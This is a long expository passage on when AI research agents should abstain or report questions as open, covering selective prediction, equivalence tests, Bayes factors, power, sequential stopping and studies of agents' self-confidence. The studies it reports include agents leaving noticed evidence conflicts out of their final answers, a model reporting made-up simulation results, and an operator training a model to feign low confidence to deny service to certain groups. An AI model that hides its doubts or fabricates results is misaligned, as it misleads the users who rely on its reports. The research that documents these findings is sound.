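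For example, a machine might fail above some fixed temperature. If it ran normally in tests up to 60 degrees and failed at 80 and above, the limit could be anywhere between 60 and 80. The classifier can safely predict that the machine will run normally at 50 degrees and fail at 90, but it must abstain at 70.

Careful investigators similarly leave a cause open when two explanations still fit. But most research questions can't be answered with certainty, because research data are almost always noisy and a single wrong measurement could eliminate the true explanation. The true explanation may also be one that nobody has thought of.

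Geifman and El-Yaniv settled for a small error rate with a guarantee. The user chooses a maximum error rate and a small probability that the guarantee will fail. The method then needs a trained network and a separate sample of cases with known answers, and it works as follows:

1. Sort the sample by the network's confidence and pick a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the cases above the threshold. From that count, calculate the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors.
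3. If this rate is below the user's maximum, lower the threshold so that the network answers more cases. If not, raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the search range each time. Divide the permitted probability of failure among the steps, so that the guarantee holds for every threshold tried.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the method guaranteed with 99.9% probability an error rate of at most 2%, while the network answered almost 60% of cases. An error meant the right category was not among the network's five best guesses.

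Such a guarantee needs many cases with known answers. In the simplest situation, the threshold is fixed in advance and the agent gets every answered case in the sample right. Being 95% confident that its true error rate is at most 5% then takes 59 answered cases, and being equally confident that it is at most 1% takes 299. Labelled photographs are easy to get, but a research agent may work for days on one analysis, and the right verdict may stay unknown for years.

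### Three ways to set the threshold

Franc and colleagues compare three ways for a user to specify how cautious a classifier should be:

- Fixed cost: The user sets the cost of each error and of abstaining, and the classifier minimizes the expected total. This is Chow's approach.
- Capped risk: The user sets a maximum error rate among the answers, and the classifier answers as many cases as it can within that limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method belongs here.
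- Required coverage: The user sets the minimum share of cases to answer, and the classifier makes as few errors as it can.

They prove that the same kind of strategy is optimal for all three. The classifier picks its best answer, gives it if the expected loss is below a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Exactly at the threshold, it may have to choose at random between answering and abstaining. Only the threshold depends on which of the three the user chose.

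A fixed penalty works best when a research agent is answering one person's question, because that person stands to lose something definite from each mistake. A cap on risk suits an organisation that runs thousands of similar analyses, such as a large retailer that tests new web pages all year.

However, the cap applies only to the average error rate. Suppose an agent under a 5% cap answers 90 easy questions with a 1% chance of error each. It can also answer ten hard questions on which it is only 60% sure, because the expected error rate over all hundred is 4.9%. The optimal strategy would include those ten, since it answers as many questions as the cap allows. In the formula that Franc and colleagues derive, the highest risk of error allowed for a single case is never below the cap. Ten people would then get firm verdicts with a 40% chance of being wrong, from an agent with an advertised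 error rate under 5%. A retailer could prevent this by also setting a minimum confidence for each verdict.

Required coverage is a poor fit for research because it can force an agent to answer when the evidence is missing. Most of the accident files that Bi and colleagues collected have no determined cause, so an agent that had to name one in half of them would mostly be guessing. Required coverage makes more sense for dividing work between an agent and a human team that can take only a limited number of cases.

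Chow's rule, which uses a fixed cost, also requires confidence scores that are calibrated probabilities. Under a cap on risk or a coverage requirement, the scores only have to put the cases in the right order, since a sample with known answers can show where to set the threshold. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, warn that confidence thresholds may fail when a predictor is not calibrated. Language models' stated probabilities are often doubtful.

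Mao and colleagues prefer to train a separate component, the rejector, to decide when to abstain. Their example is a disc of points with two straight lines through it. On one side of the first line, the labels are random. On the other side, the second line separates the two labels perfectly. A simple predictor can learn the second line while a simple rejector learns the first. If "don't know" is instead a third label scored against the other two, equally simple scoring functions can't reproduce this solution.

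Research questions often have the same structure. The direction of the shop's sales figures suggests which answer is more likely, but we can only answer the question if the test had enough visitors, ran long enough and compared similar groups. A second model could check those things without knowing which way the result went.

### Unique questions and unknown costs

The theory works best with many similar cases, known penalties, a single label for each case and reliable probabilities. Research questions often lack several of these.

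A unique question has no error rate of its own. Chow's rule still applies to it, because an agent can compare expected losses for a single decision. A guarantee like Geifman and El-Yaniv's does not apply, because it holds only for new cases from the same source as the labelled sample. An agent could group the shop's question with all tests of web pages that have a similar number of visitors. But it could equally well group it with all tests of checkout pages, and the two groups may have different error rates.

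Even for repeated questions, an error rate measured in one place can mislead in another. Suppose an agent detects 90% of real effects and wrongly reports an effect in 5% of cases where there is none. On a benchmark where half the cases contain a real effect, about 5% of its "effect" verdicts are false. At a company where only one idea in ten works, a third of the same agent's "effect" verdicts are false, even with the same settings. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) lists such shifts among the main difficulties of using selective prediction in practice, because a model's confidence can become unreliable on data unlike its training data.

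How much harm an error or an abstention does is often unknown too. Geifman and El-Yaniv ask readers to imagine putting a number on the decision to switch off a car's autopilot. Franc and colleagues note that errors and abstentions may not be measurable in the same units. For instance, a wrong medical conclusion harms people's health, while an open question takes up researchers' time.

An agent can ask the shop how bad each mistake would be compared with leaving the question open. Only these ratios matter, so two questions are enough. How many times worse would it be to roll out a useless page than to test for another six weeks? And how many times worse would it be to drop a page that works? Answers of five and two give the thresholds of 80% and 50% from the example. If the evidence is very strong, the agent doesn't need to ask. At a probability of 97%, reporting an effect is better than leaving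 the question open unless a false "effect" is more than 33 times as bad as an open question.

If nobody is available to answer, the agent can state the costs it has assumed, or leave that judgement to the reader. At a probability of 75%, it could write: "Roll the page out if a useless roll-out would cost you less than four times as much as another six weeks of testing." An owner can act on this without telling the agent anything about money. People may estimate such ratios poorly when asked, but they can at least object to an assumption the agent has stated.

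A mistake may also harm someone other than the person who asked for the analysis. A researcher who wants a publishable result may see little harm in reporting a false effect, although other scientists will waste months building on it. If strangers will read the report, the agent should probably assume that a mistake would do more harm than its user suggests.

Whoever decides how heavily to weigh each kind of error should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise, a user who dislikes a finding could increase the weight on false "effect" verdicts until the verdict becomes "inconclusive". Rabanser demonstrates a related abuse, in which a model's operator trains it to report low confidence for selected groups of people. The model then denies them service while its overall accuracy remains high.

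One label rarely fits a whole research report. The new checkout page may clearly raise sales on phones, while its effect on refunds remains uncertain. Rabanser points out that rejecting a whole complex output can be too crude, but that rejecting parts of it complicates model design and training. A research agent can at least give a separate verdict on each claim, which also makes missing evidence easier to spot.

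### Abstention when checking scientific claims

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system in which a language model breaks a scientific claim into conditions that must hold for the claim to be true, usually two to four, and marks some of them as critical. A second, smaller model then compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence and estimates how strongly the sentence supports or contradicts that condition.

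Fixed rules turn these scores into a verdict. If the evidence contradicts any critical condition, the system rejects the claim. If it supports all of them, the system accepts the claim. Otherwise, the verdict is "not enough information". The system also calculates a confidence score and withholds the verdict if that score is too low.

The researchers tested the system with six language models on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with selected evidence, and PubMedQA, a collection of medical questions to be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" from the summary of a research article. They conclude that abstention often halves the error rate and affects reliability more than the choice of model does.

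Their own figures for PubMedQA don't support this at high coverage. The best model, Flan-T5, made errors on 44% of questions when it answered all of them, 45% when it skipped the least confident tenth, and 46% when it skipped the least confident fifth. The other five models also did slightly worse when they skipped a tenth or a fifth. The error rate must fall at lower coverage, because the average error rate over the whole curve is lower than the rate at full coverage. But anyone who used this system to filter out the least confident fifth of answers would have discarded better answers than they kept. The choice of model made a much bigger difference, with error rates from 44% to 65% at full coverage.

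On SciFact, abstention did lower the error rate, from about 60% when the system gave a verdict on every claim to about 51% when it skipped a fifth of them. However, the published scores are consistent with a sample in which the right verdict for every claim was "not enough information". The system scored 100% when the researchers switched off the comparison with the evidence, which made it give its default verdict each time, and zero when they forced it to accept or reject every claim.

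If that reading is correct, the SciFact test measures how often the system reached a firm verdict on insufficient evidence, which was about 60% of the time, but not how well it recognises true or false claims. A test in which every question should stay open can also be misleading, because a program can get full marks by calling every question inconclusive without looking at the evidence.

The weak results may come from the confidence score, which depends on whichever critical condition has the clearest evidence. For the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure in children, strong evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure gives a high score even if no study included children. Abdaljalil and colleagues mention an alternative that uses the weakest critical condition, which seems more suitable when every condition must hold. They also acknowledge that a low score can mean either no evidence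 or conflicting evidence. An inconclusive report should distinguish the two, because the first calls for collecting data and the second for finding out why the studies disagree.

Abdaljalil and colleagues penalize a false acceptance more than a false rejection, much as the shop does, but they set the penalty for abstaining to zero. Under Chow's rule, the agent should then answer only when it is completely certain, so these penalties give no practical threshold. The researchers instead try every threshold and plot the results. This is a reasonable way to compare systems, but a user who wants a verdict still has to decide how heavily to penalize an inconclusive answer.

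### Stopping partway

The theory so far assumes the evidence is fixed and covers only the decision whether to answer. A research agent can also keep working, so it faces the choice again after every step.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study this choice for language models that write out their reasoning to solve a problem. They give a correct final answer a value of 1, a wrong one a value of 0, and an abstention some fixed value in between. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the system estimates the probability that the model will eventually get the answer right. It stops and abstains as soon as this probability drops below the value of abstaining. Setting the value of abstaining to 1 − *c*/*a* gives Chow's threshold, applied at every token instead of once at the end.

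With perfect estimates, the rule never does worse on average than always finishing, because it replaces an attempt with an abstention only when the abstention is worth more. It also does at least as well as deciding before the work begins. But waiting until a later checkpoint to decide can be better if unpromising attempts sometimes recover, because the rule stops those attempts too early.

In practice, estimates of whether an answer will be right are imperfect. Davidov and colleagues had two small models from 2024, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5-Math, attempt many mathematics problems, and marked each final answer as right or wrong. They trained a very small network to use the model's internal activity at each token to predict whether the answer would be right. On competition problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When the system used these predictions to abandon 90% of the attempts, 64% of the remaining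 answers were right, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. For Qwen2.5-Math, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. The small network also worked well on a set of problems it had not trained on.

These gains in accuracy are large, but the system answers very few problems. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 would give about six correct answers instead of sixteen. That may be worthwhile if wrong answers have serious consequences and a person can take over the rest. Stopping early also saves computing time, since the system stopped on average in the first half of an attempt.

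Such a rule would be harder to train for research. The small network learned from attempts at mathematics problems, whose outcomes were known because a program can check the answers. Few research questions come with thousands of finished attempts and a reliable mark for each. Progress in research can also be less steady than in a written solution. An experiment may look hopeless until someone finds a bug in the code, and an agent that stops when things look bad would never find it. Kirgis and colleagues' alarm agent already gave up on its approaches early, and a stopping rule with pessimistic estimates would have encouraged it to give up even sooner.

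Another limitation Davidov and colleagues name is that abstaining has the same value at every point. They note that a model which has nearly solved a problem should continue even if only moderately confident. In research, the value of an inconclusive report also changes as the work goes on. After one day of the checkout test, the owner would learn almost nothing from such a report, but after six weeks it could contain enough to plan around.

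## Telling "no effect" apart from "not enough data"

The new checkout page changes sales by some amount, and the owner cares whether that amount is large enough to justify switching. Before looking at the results, an agent needs to know how large a change would justify switching. Otherwise it can't tell whether the page has no useful effect or the test was too small to detect one.

### Four intervals and one threshold

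The smallest effect that matters is the effect size below which the result would change nobody's decision. Suppose the owner counts how many of every hundred visitors who reach the checkout go on to pay, and wants the new page only if it raises this figure by at least 2 points. The agent then compares the 95% confidence interval with both zero and 2 points. Here are four possible results:

| Estimated gain | 95% interval | p-value | Verdict |
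|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 points | 2.2 to 4.6 | below 0.001 | Supported: the page brings a worthwhile gain |
| 1.4 points | 0.4 to 2.4 | 0.006 | Qualified: the page brings a gain, but perhaps too small a one |
| 0.3 points | −0.7 to 1.3 | 0.56 | No relevant effect |
| 1.2 points | −0.6 to 3.0 | 0.19 | Inconclusive |

The 0.3-point interval includes zero and ends well short of 2 points, so the agent can tell the owner that any change is too small to matter. The 1.2-point interval includes a small loss, no change and a gain of 3 points, so the page may be useless or well worth having.

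A significance test compares the result only with zero. Both of these results have p-values above 0.05, so an agent that stopped there would report "no significant effect" twice, and the owner would probably drop the page both times. Murphy and colleagues documented this misreading in psychology. They found no significant change in how common it was between 2009 and 2021, though by their own argument this doesn't show that its frequency stayed the same.

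A significant result can be just as misleading when the sample is very large. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) describes two hypothetical trials of a reading app in a school district that would pay for it only if scores rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations. With 100 pupils in each group, the gain is 0.30 and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58. With 10,000 in each group, the gain is 0.03 and the interval runs from 0.002 to 0.058. Both trials have a p-value of 0.034, but the small one leaves open whether the app is worth buying, while the large one shows that it isn't.

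### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

This threshold depends on what people would do with the answer, so it can't come from the data. For chronic pain, it can come from patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a threshold of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, because patients start to call themselves "slightly better" at that point.

A theory can also supply the effect size to test against. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) give the example of a drug that halves a muscle's force, possibly by making the muscle more acidic. Earlier work suggests that the pH would have to change by about 0.3 units to halve the force. If the data show that the change was smaller than 0.1 units, acidity alone can't explain the weakness.

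When there is no practical or theoretical threshold, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, proposes using the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect reliably. With 100 people in each group, that is about 0.4 standard deviations. But the threshold then depends on the budget, and an effect of 0.3 might matter a great deal. An agent should therefore write that the data exclude effects above 0.4 and let the reader judge whether smaller ones matter.

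*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models used as graders, takes this approach. Its researchers had not fixed thresholds in advance, so they report the smallest effect each comparison rules out. This was 0.174 standard deviations in one comparison and 0.427 in a replication with another language model, Mistral. They call the Mistral result inconclusive because a threshold that large would be hard to defend.

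The owner and the agent should agree on the threshold before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the agent could turn the 1.2-point result into a finding of no effect by declaring that only gains above 3.5 points matter. Ordinary equivalence tests assume a threshold fixed in advance. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests for thresholds chosen afterwards.

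### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test starts by assuming an effect large enough to matter and looks for evidence against it. The standard version uses two one-sided tests. For the shop, the first tests whether the data would be surprising if the true gain were 2 points or more, and the second does the same for a loss of 2 points or more. If both p-values are below 0.05, the analyst concludes that any effect is too small to matter.

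Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2 gives the same answer. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. This check is slightly more lenient than using the 95% interval. For example, a gain of 1.0 with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 2.1 has a 90% interval from about 0.1 to 1.9, so the equivalence test would find no relevant effect even though the 95% interval extends past 2. The agent should therefore choose its interval in advance too.

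*REACT to NHST* (2023) points out that an equivalence test on its own has only two outcomes. The analyst either shows that the effect is negligible or fails to show it, and both the 3.4-point and the 1.2-point results fail to show it. Lakens therefore adds the usual test against zero and calls a result "undetermined" if neither test is significant. *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017) also includes an explicit "inconclusive" outcome.

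The main weakness of equivalence tests is that the result depends on the threshold, which researchers can set generously to get the answer they want. But a small study can still fail the test even with a generous threshold. Pawel and colleagues re-examined 15 effects that a project in cancer biology had treated as null results and tried to replicate. The project had counted 11 replications as successes based on non-significance alone. With a threshold of 0.74 standard deviations, which is close to what psychologists call a large effect, only four effects passed the equivalence test in both the original study and the replication. For 11 to pass, the threshold would have to be above 2 standard deviations.

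### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. *Early stopping in clinical PET studies* lists the conventional zones, in which a Bayes factor above 3 is at least moderate evidence for an effect, one below 1/3 is at least moderate evidence for no effect, and anything in between is weak evidence either way. An agent would report a result in that middle zone as inconclusive.

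Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the odds after seeing the data. If an effect and no effect were equally likely beforehand, a Bayes factor of 3 makes the probability of an effect 75%. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* calls this weak evidence, since anyone who acts on it accepts a one-in-four chance of being wrong. Given its costs, the shop needed a probability of 80%. That takes a Bayes factor of 4 if the prior odds are even, or 36 if only one new page in ten works. An agent that knows the costs and the prior odds can use those figures instead of the conventional zones.

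The edges of the middle zone are arbitrary. *Behavioral markers of motor reserve* reports Bayes factors of 0.36 and 0.26, on either side of 1/3, and sensibly treats both as weak evidence.

The main weakness of Bayes factors is that the analyst must specify which effects would be plausible if there were one. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero. For the 0.3-point result, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect depends heavily on how wide this curve is:

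- Standard deviation of 1 point: 1.9, which is inconclusive.
- Standard deviation of 2 points: 3.4, which is moderate evidence for no effect.
- Standard deviation of 5 points: 8.3, which is stronger evidence for no effect, from the same data.

The usual Bayes factor also doesn't measure whether the gain is large enough to matter, because it compares an effect of exactly zero with any other effect. Three of the effects that Pawel and colleagues examined came from large samples, and the two methods disagreed on those three. The data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero but compatible with one too small to matter.

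### Second-generation p-values

Blume, D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues (2018), in *Second-generation p-values*, calculate the proportion of the 95% interval that lies within the range of effects too small to matter. Despite the name, this proportion is not a probability. A value of 1 means the data support only negligible effects, 0 means they support only effects that matter, and any value in between is inconclusive.

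The table applies all three methods to the shop's results. The Bayes factors use the bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and here they are in favour of an effect.

| Estimated gain | Equivalence test (p-value) | Bayes factor for an effect | Second-generation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 points | 0.99 | about 390,000 | 0 |
| 1.4 points | 0.12 | 8.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 points | below 0.001 | 0.29 | 1 |
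| 1.2 points | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The second-generation p-values for 1.4 and 1.2 points are close together, although the 1.4-point result shows that the page helps at least a little and the 1.2-point result doesn't. Lakens and Delacre (2020) identify a related weakness in *Equivalence Testing and the Second Generation P-Value*. Once the interval covers the whole range of negligible effects, the value no longer depends on the estimate. For example, intervals of −5 to 5 and −3 to 7 both give 0.5. They add that a value of 0 or 1 is obvious from the interval without any calculation.

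For most reports, the best choice is probably to print the interval next to zero and the smallest effect that matters. A Bayes factor is a useful addition when the user needs a probability.

### Power

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They can control the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate from the truth and is about a quarter of the width of the 95% interval. A test has 80% power to detect an effect 2.8 times its standard error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and 80% of estimates will pass that threshold if the true effect is 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

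To detect a gain of 2 points, the shop therefore needs a standard error of about 0.7. If roughly half the visitors who reach the checkout pay, that takes about 10,000 visitors in each group. Showing that a useless page has no relevant effect takes slightly more, about 11,000. If the owner cared about gains as small as 1 point, both sample sizes would quadruple.

This calculation should be done before the test, when the owner can still decide to run it for longer. Some researchers instead calculate power afterwards from the effect they observed, to find out whether a non-significant result came from too small a sample. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call this approach "fundamentally flawed". The University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* explains that the p-value completely determines power calculated this way, so the calculation adds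 no information.

Power calculated from the observed effect can also be badly misleading, because it can make the stronger test look weaker. The test with the 0.3-point result had about three times as many visitors as the test with the 1.2-point result, and its power to detect a 2-point gain was 97.5%, compared with 59%. But power calculated from the observed effect is 9% for the 0.3-point result and 26% for the 1.2-point result.

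### When to collect more data

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, gave a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to act on. The investigator first chooses two acceptable risks: α for wrongly reporting an effect and β for wrongly reporting none. After each new case, the investigator calculates how many times more probable the data are if the gain is 2 points than if it is zero. This likelihood ratio determines the next action:

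- Accept the 2-point gain if the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α.
- Reject it, and accept zero, if the ratio is at most β/(1 − α).
- Otherwise, continue collecting data.

With both error risks set at 5%, the limits for the likelihood ratio are 19 and 1/19. The ratio for the 1.2-point result is only 1.6, which is between the limits, so the shop should keep collecting data. The ratio for the 0.3-point result is about 1/200, which is below the lower limit, so the shop can stop and accept the hypothesis of zero effect.

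The ratio for the 1.4-point result is about 22, so Wald's test would accept the 2-point gain. The test chooses between two specific values, and the estimate of 1.4 is closer to 2 than to 0. An agent that uses the test should still report the estimate. The test has no inconclusive verdict, so an investigator who runs out of time or money while the rule still requires more data has to report the question as open.

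People often stop less carefully, by checking the p-value as data arrive and ending the test once it drops below 0.05. Patra and Jha simulated this for the reading app with no real effect, checking after every ten pupils per group, up to 1,000. A false effect was reported in 37.6% of the simulated studies instead of 5%, because each check is another chance to get a low p-value and the test ends the first time that happens. Even doubling the sample just once, whenever the first result is not significant, raises the error rate from 5% to about 8%.

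A researcher who wants to check early can set stricter p-value limits in advance. For one check halfway through, Patra and Jha suggest a limit of about 0.005 at that point and 0.048 at the end, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%. For unlimited checking, they recommend e-values. An e-value is like the winnings of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis of no effect. If that hypothesis is true, the game is fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so a researcher can stop whenever the e-value reaches 20.

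The drawback of e-values is lower power. In the simulations with a real effect of 0.2, they had detected the effect in 21% of studies by the time each group had 200 pupils. A test planned for exactly 200 pupils per group would have detected it in 52%.

An agent with a limited budget should continue only if more data could plausibly change the verdict at an acceptable cost. It can estimate how much more data it needs from the width of the interval, which halves when the sample quadruples. If the 1.2-point result came from one month of traffic and the estimate stays the same, the shop would need just over two months of traffic in total to show that the page helps at all, and about five to show that the gain is below 2 points. If the owner has to choose a page sooner, the agent should stop, report the question as open and include these figures.

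Sometimes no practical test will settle the question. If the true gain is 1.9 points, the shop would need about 27 years of traffic to distinguish it from the 2-point threshold. But the owner would lose very little by choosing wrongly, because a gain so close to the threshold would leave the shop about equally well off either way.

### Problems that more data cannot fix

All of these methods assume chance is the main source of error. If the estimate is biased, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong number. An agent should therefore check for bias before running any test.

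The agent should first check that the data measure what the owner asked about. If the shop's log records clicks on the "pay" button, it includes customers whose cards the bank declined. Clicks could then rise by 3.4 points without any increase in payments.

Implausible results can reveal corrupted data. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran, 2025) studies a test between two hypotheses in which abstaining counts as an error unless someone has tampered with the data. The test accepts a hypothesis if the data resemble what it predicts, and abstains if they resemble neither prediction. For example, if payments at the shop rose by 40 points, the data would fit neither a useless page nor a good one, and the agent should suspect that the log is corrupted. But corrupted data that looked like a modest gain would pass this check.

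Confounding means that the groups differ in some other way that also affects the result. The shop assigned visitors at random, which largely prevents it. If the shop had shown the old page in November and the new one in December, Christmas shopping could explain the whole gain. Patra and Jha give the example of comparing schools that volunteered for the reading app with schools that didn't. The schools that volunteered may have had more enthusiastic teachers, and no statistical test can rule that out. The agent can calculate how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain the result, and call the question open if a difference that strong is plausible.

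Missing data can undermine even a clear result. Suppose the log failed to record whether 5% of the visitors in each group paid. If all of those visitors to the new page paid and none of those to the old page did, the estimated gain would rise from 3.4 points to 8.2. In the opposite case, it would become a loss of 1.8 points. More traffic wouldn't narrow this range as long as 5% of the payment records were still missing.

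These extremes are unlikely, so the agent should work out how large a difference between the missing visitors would change the verdict. The estimate would fall below 2 points only if the missing visitors to the new page paid at a rate about 25 points lower than the missing visitors to the old one. A gap that large is implausible if the log failed at random. But if the log failed mostly when the new page crashed, those visitors probably didn't pay, and the agent should report the test as inconclusive despite the narrow interval.

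## Whether a model's own confidence can be used

A confidence interval allows for chance, but not for a bug in the code or a column the agent misread. To apply a threshold such as "answer only if more than 80% sure", an agent must also estimate how likely its own work is to be wrong. Agents have been poor at this in most experiments, although they can calculate probabilities accurately when given all the inputs.

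### Agents that predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model estimated the probability of success before and after each attempt. Before the attempt, it could read the existing code but not run it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, with either a neutral prompt or instructions to look for bugs first.

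| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All the averages are far too high. The estimates also barely distinguished successes from failures. In random pairs of one success and one failure, the neutral reviewer had given the success the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before any work began did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, though the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible-looking change raises the reviewer's confidence. On one task, the estimate rose from 45% to 82% after the model saw a change that turned out to fail.

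Estimates made partway through were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. A rule that stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have ended many runs that went on to succeed.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend. They asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of a programming task. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others. The two experiments used different models, and Kaddour's estimates came from a separate copy of the model that read the record, so whether confidence rises or falls may depend on the set-up.

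In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine paid programming jobs. A model earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and it could decline any job. The researchers chose the jobs so that a model could do about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they took on too many jobs. After failing, some Claude models learned to decline more often and their profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

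This suggests that agents might follow Chow's rule quite well and still do badly, because they would put the wrong probability into it. Suppose a wrong answer is four times as bad as an open question, which sets the threshold for answering at 75%. An agent that is 77% sure each time but right 22% of the time will answer every question, and the result will be about three times as bad as leaving them all open.

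### Conflicts missing from the final answer

An agent may record good reasons for doubt in its working notes and leave them out of its report. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested this with search questions that the underlying models answered confidently but wrongly from memory, so the evidence an agent found would often contradict the model's remembered answer. A judge model read each record to see whether the agent had noticed a conflict and whether its wrong final answers expressed any uncertainty.

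On one set of questions, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 scored 90 out of 100 for detecting conflicts, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Yet its wrong answers often didn't mention the conflicts. On another set, 14% of its wrong answers expressed uncertainty, compared with under 2% of those from an agent running GPT-5.

Sun and colleagues also report that agents encounter the conflict early. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, the right answer most often first appeared in the opening tenth. This is weaker evidence, because an agent can copy a search result without detecting that it contradicts anything.

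When a short instruction told both agents to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts, they admitted doubt on about 61% of their wrong answers, so they were able to express doubt when asked. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30% to 23%, but the user may still be better off, because wrong answers without a warning fell from roughly 69% of questions to 30%. Sun and colleagues counted warnings only on wrong answers, so we don't know how often the agent also doubted right ones, and an agent that doubted everything would score 100%.

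### Problems where models update correctly

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model's own confidence can be used. The researchers invented worlds with eight fictional classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave the model the prior probability of each class and the exact chances of each experimental result, and asked it to work out which class a hidden protein belonged to. Models that answered immediately were far off. Recent models that reasoned first gave probabilities very close to the exact answer, and the best model identified proteins as well as exact calculation did.

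In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so the model has to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but without a way to run code, it reported made-up simulation results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a sound simulation and again came close to the best possible result.

The models were less consistent across conversations. When asked about related events in separate chats, they often gave probabilities that contradicted each other, such as by rating an event as more likely than a broader event that includes it. Within one chat, Gemini did this in only 10% of cases. An agent that works over many sessions should therefore record its probabilities and carry them into later sessions.

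In the protein puzzles, the list of possible answers is complete and the stated chances are true, so the agent can calculate the right probability. In the programming tasks, nobody tells the agent how often a change that looks right is wrong, or how often its own review misses a bug. Data analysis involves both kinds of problem. If the statistical model is correct, the agent can calculate how strongly the data support an effect, but it must also judge whether the model is correct, and there is no formula for doing so.

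### Measuring a material with a flawed simulator

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tests that judgement. Agents had to estimate three thermal properties of a simulated plate of unknown material, heated on one side. For each property, they had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true value. They received one set of measurements, could design four more experiments, and could fit a supplied simulator to the results.

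Nine models attempted each of 93 tasks three times. In 38 of the tasks, the simulator lacked some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate or heat escaping through its sides, and the models got no warning of this. When the physics was right, the leading models gave sound answers even if the simulator's settings were too coarse or the first data were weak. The table shows how often their 95% ranges contained the true value in the 38 tasks with missing physics.

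| Model | Default setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 17% |

Fable and Astra did not succeed by giving wide ranges. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus, and its ranges were no wider than Opus's. In one practice task, the material conducted heat better when hot, but the simulator treated conductivity as constant. The true conductivity at room temperature was 0.70. Opus heated the plate strongly in every experiment and reported a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, where ignoring the effect of temperature causes little error, and reported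 0.68 to 0.72.

Opus also had evidence that something was wrong, since in a typical task with missing physics its final fit missed the data by 21 times the measurement noise. Noticing the problem helped, but not enough. When Opus named the missing effect, its ranges still contained the true value only 77% of the time, compared with 82% for Astra when Astra had not named the effect.

Telling the three Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges changed nothing. Telling them Astra's strategy brought their estimates closer to the truth, but their ranges also shrank and contained the truth hardly more often. More reasoning helped these models a great deal, though Opus wrote about twenty times as much text per task at its highest setting. Length alone can't explain the improvement, because Qwen wrote nearly as much by default and was still wrong most of the time.

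The result for Fable and Astra shows that an agent's stated uncertainty can be reliable even when its model of the world is wrong, at least in a domain with a few well-known pitfalls. An accurate prediction does not show that the agent's explanation is right. In every task with missing physics, the current Claude models and Astra predicted a further, hidden measurement within their stated range, including the many tasks where Opus had the material's properties wrong. An agent could likewise forecast a shop's sales accurately while crediting the wrong cause.

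### Stated confidence

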